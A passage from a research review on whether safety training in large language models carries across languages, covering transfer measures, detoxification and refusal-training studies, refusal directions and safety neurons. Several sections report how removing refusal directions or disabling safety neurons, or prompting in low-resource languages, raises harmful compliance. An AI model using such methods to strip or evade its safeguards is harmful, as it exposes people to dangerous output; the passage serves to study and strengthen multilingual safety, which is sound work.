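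MMD is easier to calculate, but estimates from small samples are too high. With the same 4,096 independent dimensions, two samples of 128 prompts from one distribution have averages about 8 units apart, although the true MMD is 0. As with CKA, leaving out each prompt's comparison with itself removes the bias from the squared distance.

The problem is worse for Wasserstein distance. Two random points in this space are typically 90.5 units apart, so even the best pairing of two ordinary-sized samples from the same distribution leaves paired points nearly that far apart on average. A real shift of 10 units raises the typical distance only to 91.1. A common shortcut is to treat the activations as normally distributed. Wasserstein-2, the square root of the smallest average squared distance, then depends only on means and covariances. Mehra and colleagues used class means and covariances in this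 way to reduce the computation their measure requires.

### A head-to-head test on six pairs of tasks

Gao compared overlap with divergences using BERT and GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Gao fine-tuned BERT on a source task (inference between sentences, paraphrase detection or sentiment classification), then measured its error on a different target dataset for inference, paraphrase or sentence similarity, without training on the target. For each measure, Gao used linear regression to calculate R², the share of the variation in error that the measure accounts for. Gao also tested "effective task complexity", the entropy of the cluster sizes when an algorithm clusters the target activations.

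Gao concludes that overlap and complexity predict error and that divergences do not. But the paper also lists the error and every measure for all six pairs, and regressions on those values give different results:

| Measure | R² reported | R² recomputed from the listed values |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap rate | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Effective task complexity | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Wasserstein-2 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
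| MMD | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.14 |

KL and MMD do predict error much less well than overlap, but Wasserstein-2 is almost as good. It ranks the pairs slightly better than overlap does, with one swap between neighbours instead of two. A change of units cannot explain the discrepancy because it would not affect R². The paper also gives slopes of −0.44 for overlap and 0.25 for Wasserstein-2, while the listed values give −0.80 and 1.97. The paper does not explain how the divergences were estimated, or whether they were estimated from text or activations. If activations were used, the comparison is between two measures of learned features.

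The complexity values cannot be right as described. Gao sets the number of clusters to the number of target labels, which is two for the inference and paraphrase targets. The entropy of two clusters is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, but the four values for these targets range from 0.89 to 1.18. Measuring entropy in bits would raise the maximum to 1, and three of the four values would still exceed it.

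The paper's theorem also has a fault. It bounds the target error by the source error plus several penalties, one of them proportional to 1 − FOR. The proof derives a penalty based on √(1 − FOR) and then replaces it using √(1 − *x*) ≤ 1 − *x*, which is false for every *x* between 0 and 1. At an overlap of 0.61, the square root is 0.62 and its replacement is only 0.39. The square-root form is therefore the looser bound, although Gao calls it "tighter".

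The theorem would still be false with the square root restored. Suppose the target has only one subtask and the same inputs as the source, but every label is reversed. Then overlap is 1 and complexity is 0, so both penalties are zero. With enough source data, the theorem would imply that the target error is close to zero, but a model that makes no errors on the source gets every target example wrong.

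The paper also reports only six of the nine possible pairs of its three sources and three targets. It does not explain how a sentiment classifier could detect paraphrases without any training on them. Given these problems, neither column of R² values is good evidence about transfer.

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) made a larger comparison on image classifiers in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They grouped test images by predicted class and measured separation as how far the centres of these groups lay from the overall centre. They compared this with the Fréchet distance between training and test activations, calculated using the shortcut based on means and covariances. Across corrupted versions of three image collections, including 95 test sets from one collection, separation had an average R² of 0.96 to 0.97 with test error, compared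 with 0.85 to 0.87 for Fréchet distance.

The disadvantage of distance was clearest among heavily corrupted images. Two test sets had Fréchet distances of 223.4 and 224.0, but the model classified 61% of one correctly and 47% of the other. Overall, distance ordered the test sets nearly as well as separation did, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 against 0.99. This is better evidence for features than Gao's, but it concerns a finished classifier, not the effects of further training. The method also needs predictions in more than one class, so it could not rank targets on which a chat model answers every prompt.

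### Scores that use target labels

Another group of measures estimates how well a pretrained model would do after training on the target. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, use the source model's own outputs. They run it on every target input and record the probability θ(*x*)<sub>z</sub> of each source label *z*. From these they estimate how often each target label *y* accompanies each source label, and then score the resulting predictions:

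$$\mathrm{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_z \hat P(y_i \mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z$$

Higher LEEP scores are better, and the maximum is 0. For refusal, the source labels would be "refuse" and "answer" and the target labels "harmful" and "harmless". Like the distance of Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, LEEP would not detect swapped labels. A model that confidently refused every harmless prompt and answered every harmful one would score a perfect 0, because the middle step would map "answer" to "harmful".

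You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, ignore the old outputs and use only the activations *F* and the target labels *y*. They consider every set of weights *w* that a new linear output layer could have, and average the probability of the labels over all of them:

$$p(y \mid F) = \int p(w)\,p(y \mid F, w)\,dw$$

LogME measures how well a linear model can predict labels from a language model's features. It is the log probability of the labels per example, where the probability is averaged over possible weights, and the noise level and typical weight size are chosen to maximise it. Using only the best weights would favour models with many features, since those can fit almost any labels. For refusal, LogME would be high wherever activations for harmful and harmless requests are easy to separate, including in languages where the model recognises harm and answers anyway. A developer could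 therefore use LogME to find where a few labelled examples would repair refusal, which overlap with the source does not measure.

Tests of these scores show that a benchmark can easily make a score look more predictive than it is. LEEP's main tests used 200 target tasks for each source model, with between 2 and 100 classes. Both the score and accuracy tend to fall as classes are added, so some of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the target task. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) compared such scores with a fixed ranking of the models, based mainly on size, that ignored the target data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true order, the fixed ranking averaged 0.91 and LogME, the best of the scores, averaged 0.57. Differences in score also didn't reliably show how large the differences in accuracy were. On one dataset, the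 same LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 percentage points.

### A fair test on refusal

A fair test needs overlap measured before safety training, but Gao measured it after fine-tuning on the source. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, show that it can be measured earlier. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation as a long list of features, nearly all zero for any one input. They predicted which features fine-tuning would change by putting worked examples from the training data into the original model's prompt and recording which features shifted. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57 of the 100 features predicted to shift most were among the 100 that shifted most after training. They then scored each academic subject by how strongly its own worked examples moved the predicted features.

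In three models fine-tuned on 817 mathematics problems, this score had a correlation of at least 0.75 with how much accuracy changed in each subject. But the calculation included only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to inflate a correlation. The score also doesn't predict whether accuracy rises or falls, and it worked poorly for reinforcement learning. A developer would need to know the direction, since training that weakened refusal in some language would be worse than training that had no effect there.

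The researcher should also choose the layer, token position and number of components using only source data, and compute overlap and distance on the same activations. Otherwise, a difference between the two measures may come from the choice of text or activations. The researcher should then fit the relation between predictor and refusal on some languages and styles, and use it to predict refusal on others. Closely related languages should stay on the same side of the split, or the test will overstate how well the predictor works on new languages.

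Refusal rates near 100% leave little room for improvement, so gains in percentage points can mislead. A rise from 50% to 73% (23 points) is the same change in log-odds as a rise from 95% to 98.1% (about 3 points). Comparing log-odds is also closer to the derivation in the previous section, which concerns the refusal score rather than the refusal rate. Gains in refusing harmful prompts also need to be weighed against any rise in over-refusal.

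Researchers should control separately for a model's general ability in the target language. A model with little ability in a language may neither separate harmful prompts from harmless ones nor refuse them, and overlap would then predict refusal only because both reflect that ability. Gao's results illustrate the problem, since moving to a larger BERT cut the error by 0.02 to 0.04 but raised overlap by only 0.01 or 0.02. By the recomputed slope, that increase in overlap would account for at most about half of the improvement. A researcher can include accuracy on harmless tasks in the regression and check whether overlap still improves the prediction. Overlap should also predict refusal better than a fixed ranking of languages by their share of web text, much as Singh and colleagues tested LogME against a ranking by size.

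Six points are far too few for a convincing test. With six independent pairs and an R² of 0.71, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying correlation runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.98. With 50 pairs, it would run from 0.74 to 0.91. Languages from one family, or rewordings of one set of requests, are not independent, so a convincing test would need more targets than this calculation suggests.

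## English safety training measured in other languages

Translation can separate the effects of distributional distance and feature overlap, because it changes most of the words in a request but keeps its meaning. Researchers can also test a model on the same prompts in many languages, so differences in the results aren't caused by some test sets containing harder requests. But models are trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and this may affect the results more than distance or overlap does.

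### English-only detoxification in 17 languages

Li and colleagues trained six open models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages, including English, and sampled 25 continuations of each. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the continuations for toxicity. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages. The last column shows the correlation, across languages, between the percentage fall in toxicity and bilingual sentence retrieval accuracy, which measures how similarly a model represents two languages.

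| Model | Weights trained | Toxic before | Toxic after | Correlation with retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | All | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.73 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | All | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.59 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | Small adapters | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Small adapters | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Small adapters | 64.2% | 20.1% | Not reported |
| Aya-23 (8B) | Small adapters | 56.8% | 23.2% | Not reported |

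The larger models improved less, probably because Li and colleagues trained only adapters, small sets of added weights that made up less than 2% of the total. The smaller BLOOM model also stayed more toxic when they trained it this way than when they trained all its weights. All six models wrote less fluently after training.

To find out why English training worked in other languages, Li and colleagues studied the neurons in mGPT's feed-forward layers. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the activations and, when active, makes certain words more likely. They used a toxicity classifier trained on English comments to identify 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic prompts and contributed to toxic text. Several of these neurons each promoted words on a single theme in many languages. Suppressing all 36 cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032,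 on a scale from 0 to 1. English DPO also reduced their activity in every language.

The intervention is good evidence that the languages share features that cause toxic text, but it doesn't show that DPO works only through those neurons. Detoxification may transfer more easily than refusal, because the model only has to stop promoting certain words, whereas a refusal replaces the whole reply. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which refusal of malicious instructions transferred poorly.

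### What retrieval accuracy measures

To calculate retrieval accuracy, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language. For each Korean prompt, for example, they found the English prompt with the most similar activation and counted a success if it was the translation. They did this at every layer and averaged the results. Guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. A model can do much better only if it encodes differences in meaning along similar directions in both languages, so retrieval accuracy measures shared features. But it covers every kind of meaning, so a model could match prompts by topic alone, even if it represented toxicity differently in the two languages.

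Retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages in mGPT (a correlation of 0.73) and about a third in the smaller BLOOM model. With 16 languages besides English, the 95% confidence interval for the mGPT correlation is roughly 0.37 to 0.90, so the differences between the four models may be due to chance.

The languages are not independent either. Seven Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy in mGPT and the largest falls in toxicity. They also share an alphabet and many words with English, so a measure of distance between texts might have identified the same group. Li and colleagues did not test any divergence measure, so they cannot rule this out.

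### Pretraining data as a rival predictor

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, trained newer models on the same DPO dataset and compared six predictors of transfer. One was each language's share of Common Crawl, as a stand-in for pretraining data. Another was the average cosine similarity between activations for sentences in that language and in English. A third was subword overlap, the share of word pieces that two languages have in common. The other three were each language's similarity to English in family, geography and syntax.

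The three linguistic predictors did not correlate significantly with transfer. The table gives the rank correlations for the other three predictors. A positive value means toxicity fell more in languages that scored higher on the predictor.

| Model | Subword overlap | Sentence similarity | Common Crawl share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Aya Expanse | −0.24 | −0.47 | −0.04 |
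| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.44 |

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that pretraining data best explains the differences between languages. It is the most consistent of the three predictors, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.17 for subword overlap and 0.14 for sentence similarity. However, it predicted almost nothing for the Aya models, whose developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages. Common Crawl may be a poor guide to those models' training data, but each language's share of the Aya Collection, a multilingual dataset used to train them, predicted no better.

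The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports correlations with data share that are significant at the 1% level for all four models outside the Aya family. With one data point for each of 16 languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.62 to be significant at that level. A correlation of 0.30 would need more than 70 independent points. The tests presumably counted several observations per language, which are not independent. With one point per language, the only significant correlation in the table is 0.67, for sentence similarity in the base version of Gemma 2.

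The study also isn't an exact replication of the retrieval result, because average cosine similarity can be high when retrieval accuracy is low, and vice versa. Suppose two English sentences have activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their translations have (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), where the third coordinate marks the language. The similarity between each sentence and its translation is only 0.45, yet retrieval is perfect. Now suppose the English activations are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and the translations have the same two activations, swapped. Similarity rises to 0.99, but retrieval fails every time. Language models often have large components common to all their activations, so average similarity may be a poor measure of shared meaning. This could explain why Neplenbroek and colleagues reproduced the earlier finding only for the Gemma models.

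Neither study tested KL divergence, Wasserstein distance or MMD. Subword overlap comes closest to a distance between texts, though it only compares which word pieces occur, not how often. It predicted transfer about as well as sentence similarity did, so this study does not support the claim that shared features predict transfer better than distance does.

The training method also mattered. DPO lowered the average score of Llama 3.1's most toxic non-English continuations from 0.539 to 0.341. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred continuations from the same dataset raised it to 0.566. Both methods used the same training prompts and starting model, so neither the distance between prompts nor feature overlap before training could have predicted the difference.

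### Separating data volume from overlap

If pretraining data affects transfer by creating feature overlap, both will correlate with transfer, and whichever the researcher measures more accurately may look like the better predictor.

The usual test holds one predictor fixed and checks whether the other still predicts transfer. For the base version of Gemma 2, transfer correlated at 0.67 with similarity and 0.60 with data share. If the two predictors correlate at 0.8, holding similarity fixed cuts the correlation between data share and transfer to 0.14, as one would expect if data share affected transfer mainly through similarity. If they correlate at only 0.3, that correlation falls only to 0.56, and data share must also affect transfer in some other way. Neither Li and colleagues nor Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted the two predictors together.

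Some experimental evidence supports the first link, that more training data leads to more overlap between languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares small models that each learned a single language from 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. The similarity between the English models' representations and the others', measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), rose with each increase in training text. The models had no text in common, so the increase can't come from seeing the two languages side by side. But CKA ignores rotation, so it can't show whether the languages use the same directions, which is necessary for transfer within one model.

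The evidence from within multilingual models is correlational. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) identifies the neurons most involved in safe behaviour for each language. High-resource languages share many of these neurons, while low-resource languages share fewer with them and with one another. Strengthening the neurons reduced harmful output in languages that already used a set similar to English's.

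Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found the same chain of causes. Several of the studies identify pretraining coverage as the main bottleneck, and most attribute weak transfer to the uneven representations it produces. The review is a useful record of what researchers believe, but it covers only studies published in English and does not pool effect sizes or test the explanations against each other. In one of the reviewed studies, Bansal and Mishra chose a few training languages from clusters with similar representations and reported that safety learned from them generalised broadly.

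### Refusal training in one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on refusal itself. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, so the models answered most harmful prompts. They then used DPO to teach refusal again in different combinations of 12 European languages. The table shows the attack success rates.

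| Training languages | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

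Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone is not enough. Their results support this for the larger model, where attacks in low-resource languages succeeded about 12 times as often after English-only training as after training on all 12 languages. Still, English-only training stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against that model in languages the training did not include. In the smaller model, English-only training worked better than training on all 12 languages.

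The English run had only a twelfth as many examples as the full set, which could explain its weaker result in the 70B model. Training on six times as many examples, all in high-resource languages, lowered attack success in low-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling the data by adding the low-resource languages lowered it to 0.8%. The choice of languages therefore seems to matter more than the number of examples, though runs of equal size would test this better.

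The experiment may overstate the transfer from English for two reasons. Removing the refusal direction probably left much of Llama's earlier safety training in place, so the English examples may have restored multilingual refusal instead of teaching it. The 8B model also answered in English much more often after English-only training, and the share of replies in the language of the question fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Slovenian request still counts as safe, so some of the measured transfer may come from the model switching to English.

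Attack success rates do not closely follow the amount of pretraining data in each language. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe Latvian and Lithuanian as the most underrepresented of the 12 languages. But in the 70B model with English-only safety training, attacks succeeded more often in Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%) than in Lithuanian (8.2%) or Latvian (7.5%).

They also trained the 8B model on each language separately and tested each version in all 12. Training on English left an average attack success rate of 2.7% in the other 11 languages, compared with 22.0% for training on Latvian. The simplest explanation based on data volume gives each language one score as a training language and another as a test language. The expected result for any pair is the overall average, adjusted for those two scores.

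Attack success rates between closely related languages were lower than such a model predicts. Fitted to the published results, the model predicts an average rate of 12.5% for four pairs (Spanish and Portuguese, Polish and Czech, Czech and Slovak, and Lithuanian and Latvian). The actual average was 7.0%, and the rate was below the prediction in all eight directions. Italian was an exception, with an attack success rate of 13.4% after training on French, compared with a predicted 3.6%.

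The amount of training text in each language can't easily explain why particular language pairs do better, so the relation between the two languages must matter as well. The relevant factor could be feature overlap or textual distance, since related languages share both features and words.

In the same results, transfer depends on direction. Training on English left 6.2% attack success in Latvian, but training on Latvian left 35.0% in English. A symmetric distance between the two languages cannot explain this gap on its own, because it is the same in both directions. Part of the gap arises because Latvian training worked less well even in Latvian. Measured in log-odds, English training's gain in Latvian was 50% of its gain in English, while Latvian training's gain in English was 66% of its smaller gain in Latvian. For English and Lithuanian, the figures are 53% and 80%. The one-step model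 predicts this pattern if the harmful-minus-harmless difference is shorter in the Baltic languages than in English. With only one run per language, this explanation is only a hypothesis to test.

In other training experiments, attack success varied with the model and the test. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B on high-resource languages only, then measured attack success rates of 1.2% and 5.9%, respectively, on AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful prompts. On MultiJail, a different multilingual set, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4%. Averages can also obscure near-total failure in one language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), standard fine-tuning and DPO left Qwen3-8B with an attack success rate of about 95% on MultiJail in one low-resource language, while no other language in the comparison exceeded 36%.

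### What developers report about current models

Released models still differ widely in how well they resist attacks across languages. On Krasnodębska and colleagues' test set, attacks on the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 2.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 18.5% in low-resource ones. For the 70B version, the figures were 1.6% and 4.4%. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B succeeded no more than 2% of the time in any of the 12 languages, and the model almost always refused with the same English sentence. Switching to a fixed English reply may be an effective way to make refusal hold across languages, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't read English.

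Developers' own summaries for frontier models are less specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that output quality varies by language. Its summary reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but does not break this down by language. The card's multilingual performance section covers GMMLU and MILU, which test knowledge and reasoning rather than refusal. Anthropic's July summary for Claude Opus 5 reported high rates of harmless responses, also without separate results for each language.

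A failure rate combined across languages can hide the failures that matter most here. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered 92% of the Tajik requests in Ivanova's tests, but if Tajik made up only 1% of all test requests, those answers would raise the combined rate by less than one percentage point.

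## Refusal directions compared across languages

Training experiments measure how far refusal carries over to another language but don't explain why. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for the reason inside finished chat models. They compared the directions, neurons or chains of neurons that refusal depends on in different languages, and checked whether languages that share more of them with English are also better protected.

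### Parallel directions in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 languages to create the PolyRefuse dataset, and computed refusal directions in different languages. These were nearly parallel. Removing the English direction made models answer almost every harmful prompt in most other languages, whatever their script or family. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, usually raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher.

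Languages with parallel refusal directions still differed in how often models complied with harmful prompts. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The two kinds of prompt formed distinct clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages, and the harmful prompts that a model answered lay between the clusters. When the researchers shifted the activations of refused prompts towards those of answered ones, the models stopped refusing 20% to 70% of them. The opposite shift made the models refuse nearly all the prompts they had answered.

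A prompt's position between the clusters therefore affects whether the model refuses it. It is less clear whether separation also explains the differences between languages. Across the five languages for which Wang and colleagues list silhouette scores, the rank correlation between those scores and compliance is −1.0 in Gemma-2-9B, as their explanation predicts, but only −0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and −0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yoruba's surprisingly high scores, noted earlier, partly explain the weak correlations.

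Their choice of prompts may also make the directions look more alike than they are. Before computing a direction, they discarded harmful prompts for which the model's first token was more likely to begin an answer than a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a fifth of harmful prompts in some language, and the mean activation for these differs from that for harmless prompts by (4, 3), as in English. For the other four-fifths, the difference is (−3, 4). Using only the refused prompts gives a cosine of 1 with English, while using all of them gives 0.24. The higher figure describes only how the model refuses when it does, but a forecast of generalisation also has to cover the prompts it might answer.

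A single direction may not capture every kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that removing a safety direction eliminated nearly all refusals of two sets of harmful prompts, but that models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in categories unrelated to safety.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova added three more and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

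| Language | Compliance | Silhouette score | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Compliance was higher where separation was weaker, with a rank correlation of −0.9. Five languages are too few to establish this, since a correlation at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. Translation quality could also contribute, because a garbled translation may no longer be recognisably harmful, which would weaken separation and raise compliance. Ivanova used machine translation and checked the results using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident in the Bashkir.

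Ivanova concludes from the last column that the English direction has limited effect in languages the model represents poorly. But adding it lowered compliance by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 49 in Tajik, compared with 24 in Belarusian, where compliance was lower to begin with. In log-odds, the reductions were about 2.3 in Bashkir, 2.7 in Tajik and 3.5 in Belarusian. The direction was therefore somewhat weaker in Bashkir and Tajik, but most of the remaining compliance gap between them and Belarusian existed before the intervention.

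Removing a direction creates the opposite measurement problem. Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that even a complete loss of refusal could raise it by only 12 and 8 points. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the actual rise by the largest possible one:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here *c* is the compliance rate. A value of 1 means that the model lost all its remaining refusals, and a negative value means that it refused more often than before. Her compliance rates give these values:

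| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ivanova concludes that refusal directions transfer if they come from a language in which the model already refuses fairly well, and that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. The figures largely support the conclusion about Bashkir. But removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian, a larger share than removing the Belarusian direction eliminated in Tajik.

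The correction also magnifies noise. The model refused only about 46 of the 572 harmful prompts in Tajik, so six changed judgements move Δ by 0.13. Removing a direction tests only the prompts that the model still refuses. The value of 0.89 means that most of those refusals depend on the English direction, but it does not explain why the model answered the other 526 or so prompts.

At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was nearly at a right angle to it (cosine about −0.01), much like the Tajik one. Across all layers, Bashkir's similarity to English peaked at around layers 35 to 40, while Tajik's weaker peak was at around layers 20 to 25. Ivanova therefore describes geometry and behaviour as partly dissociated. Directions that look unrelated at one layer can still affect refusal, as the Tajik direction did in Belarusian, and a signal resembling English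 refusal can exist at another layer without producing refusals.

Timing could explain part of this. If layer 32 converted the refusal signal into an apology, for example, a signal that became strong only at layer 35 would come too late. However, the highest of many cosines is likely to be fairly high by chance, so the peaks would be more informative if they were compared with those from the same search on unrelated directions. Noise could also have lowered the cosines at layer 30. If Ivanova kept the filter that discards answered prompts, few Bashkir and Tajik prompts would have remained for estimating a direction.

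### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, using literal translations of harmful questions and versions that native speakers adapted to local culture and usage. For the literal translations, the retained components at layer 16 were:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
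|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

All but one of the retained components are below 10%, and half are negative, mainly because of the angles between these languages' directions and the English ones. The harmful-minus-harmless differences in these languages were 0.28 to 0.60 times as long as the English ones, so the retained components would have been 28% to 60% if the directions had been parallel.

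The harmless prompts are a serious confound because they came from different datasets in different languages. The English prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi prompts from a collection of translated sentences, and the rest from multilingual instruction data. Suppose that in the toy model, harmful prompts differ from comparable harmless ones by (4, 3) in both English and Swahili. If the topics in the Swahili dataset shift its harmless average by (2.4, 1.8), the measured difference falls to (1.6, 1.2) and the retained component to 40%, even though the model represents harm identically in both languages.

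The study also compares the literal and localised prompts within each language. It subtracts the average for harmless prompts from the average for each version, and the two resulting directions have cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. The study takes this as evidence that the model understands the two versions similarly. But subtracting the same harmless average from both pushes the cosine towards 1 if that average is far from the other two. For example, if the harmless average is (0, 0), the literal average (10, 1) and the localised average (10, −1), the cosine is 0.98, but the model would still treat the two versions differently if the second coordinate triggered refusal.

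More importantly, the study did not score any generated answers for refusal or harm, because the researchers considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages. Instead, they calculated the probability of a list of standard refusal phrases, which averaged about 1%. The models could have refused in other words, and there is no matching figure for English. This probability also did not follow the retained component. For literal prompts, it was 3.6% in Hausa, where the retained components were all close to zero, and 0.2% in Swahili.

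Native speakers who commented on some of the models' answers judged Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili, which is consistent with its retained component of 27%. They also found many failures of basic language ability. For example, Qwen2.5 answered one Twi question in French and apologised that the question appeared to be in Wolof. When a model handles a language this poorly, a low retained component may reflect poor comprehension more than a specific failure of safety training.

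Aziz and colleagues found that a direction from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones. Their tests included Amharic and Swahili in the same Llama and Qwen models. Good separation is possible with a small retained component if prompts of the same kind vary little along the direction, but not with a negative one, because harmful prompts then score lower than harmless ones on average. The two studies used different layers, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to compute their direction. They also translated the same harmless prompts into every language, which makes their comparison more reliable.

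They found a different cause of failed refusals. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along the refusal direction, so fewer of them reached the range in which models refuse, as in the earlier example of a misplaced threshold. Adding the direction restored many refusals, but low-resource languages needed more of it, and the models still answered some prompts. An intervention calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts in these languages from 34 points to 54.5.

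Their test of separation may have been too easy, however. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions, which a model could distinguish from harmful ones by topic. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used harmless prompts that are difficult to tell from harmful ones, and found that representations of harmfulness were worse in lower-resource languages. Poor representations could therefore contribute to failures that, on easier prompts, seem to come entirely from the threshold.

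### Shared neurons and pathways

A direction summarises thousands of neurons, so languages could have similar directions while relying on different neurons. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens, for neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. They counted a neuron as shared if it met this condition in both English and another language. Miao and colleagues examined the feed-forward layers and linked safety neurons in neighbouring layers into chains, which they call pathways, if the neurons tended to be active together or one affected the other.

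Both groups disabled the shared components and compared the effect with that of disabling the same number of random ones. The table shows attack success rates in languages other than English on AdvBench-x, the set of translated harmful prompts.

| Components and model | Unmodified | Random ones disabled | Shared ones disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 18.1% | 18.4% | 27.6% |
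| Pathways, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |

The attack success rates are not comparable between the two studies. Both used GPT-4o as the judge, but for the unmodified Llama model in Bengali, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of at least 65.7% and Miao and colleagues report 40.1%. The contrast within each study is clearer. Disabling random components had almost no effect, so refusal in these languages depends on the selected ones.

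This is still weak evidence that sharing matters, because most neurons contribute little to any one behaviour. A better comparison would disable the same number of safety neurons that a language does not share with English. Disabling all of a language's safety neurons raised attack success by 37 points in Llama and 26 in Qwen3, while disabling only the shared ones raised it by 6 and 9, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two losses as comparable. The averages cover slightly different languages and the full set contains more neurons, but refusal seems to depend heavily on neurons that are not shared. The pathway results are harder to interpret. In Qwen3, disabling the shared part of the pathways raised attack success to 91.7%, but disabling the whole pathways raised it only to 82.7%, so some of the remaining connections may work against refusal.

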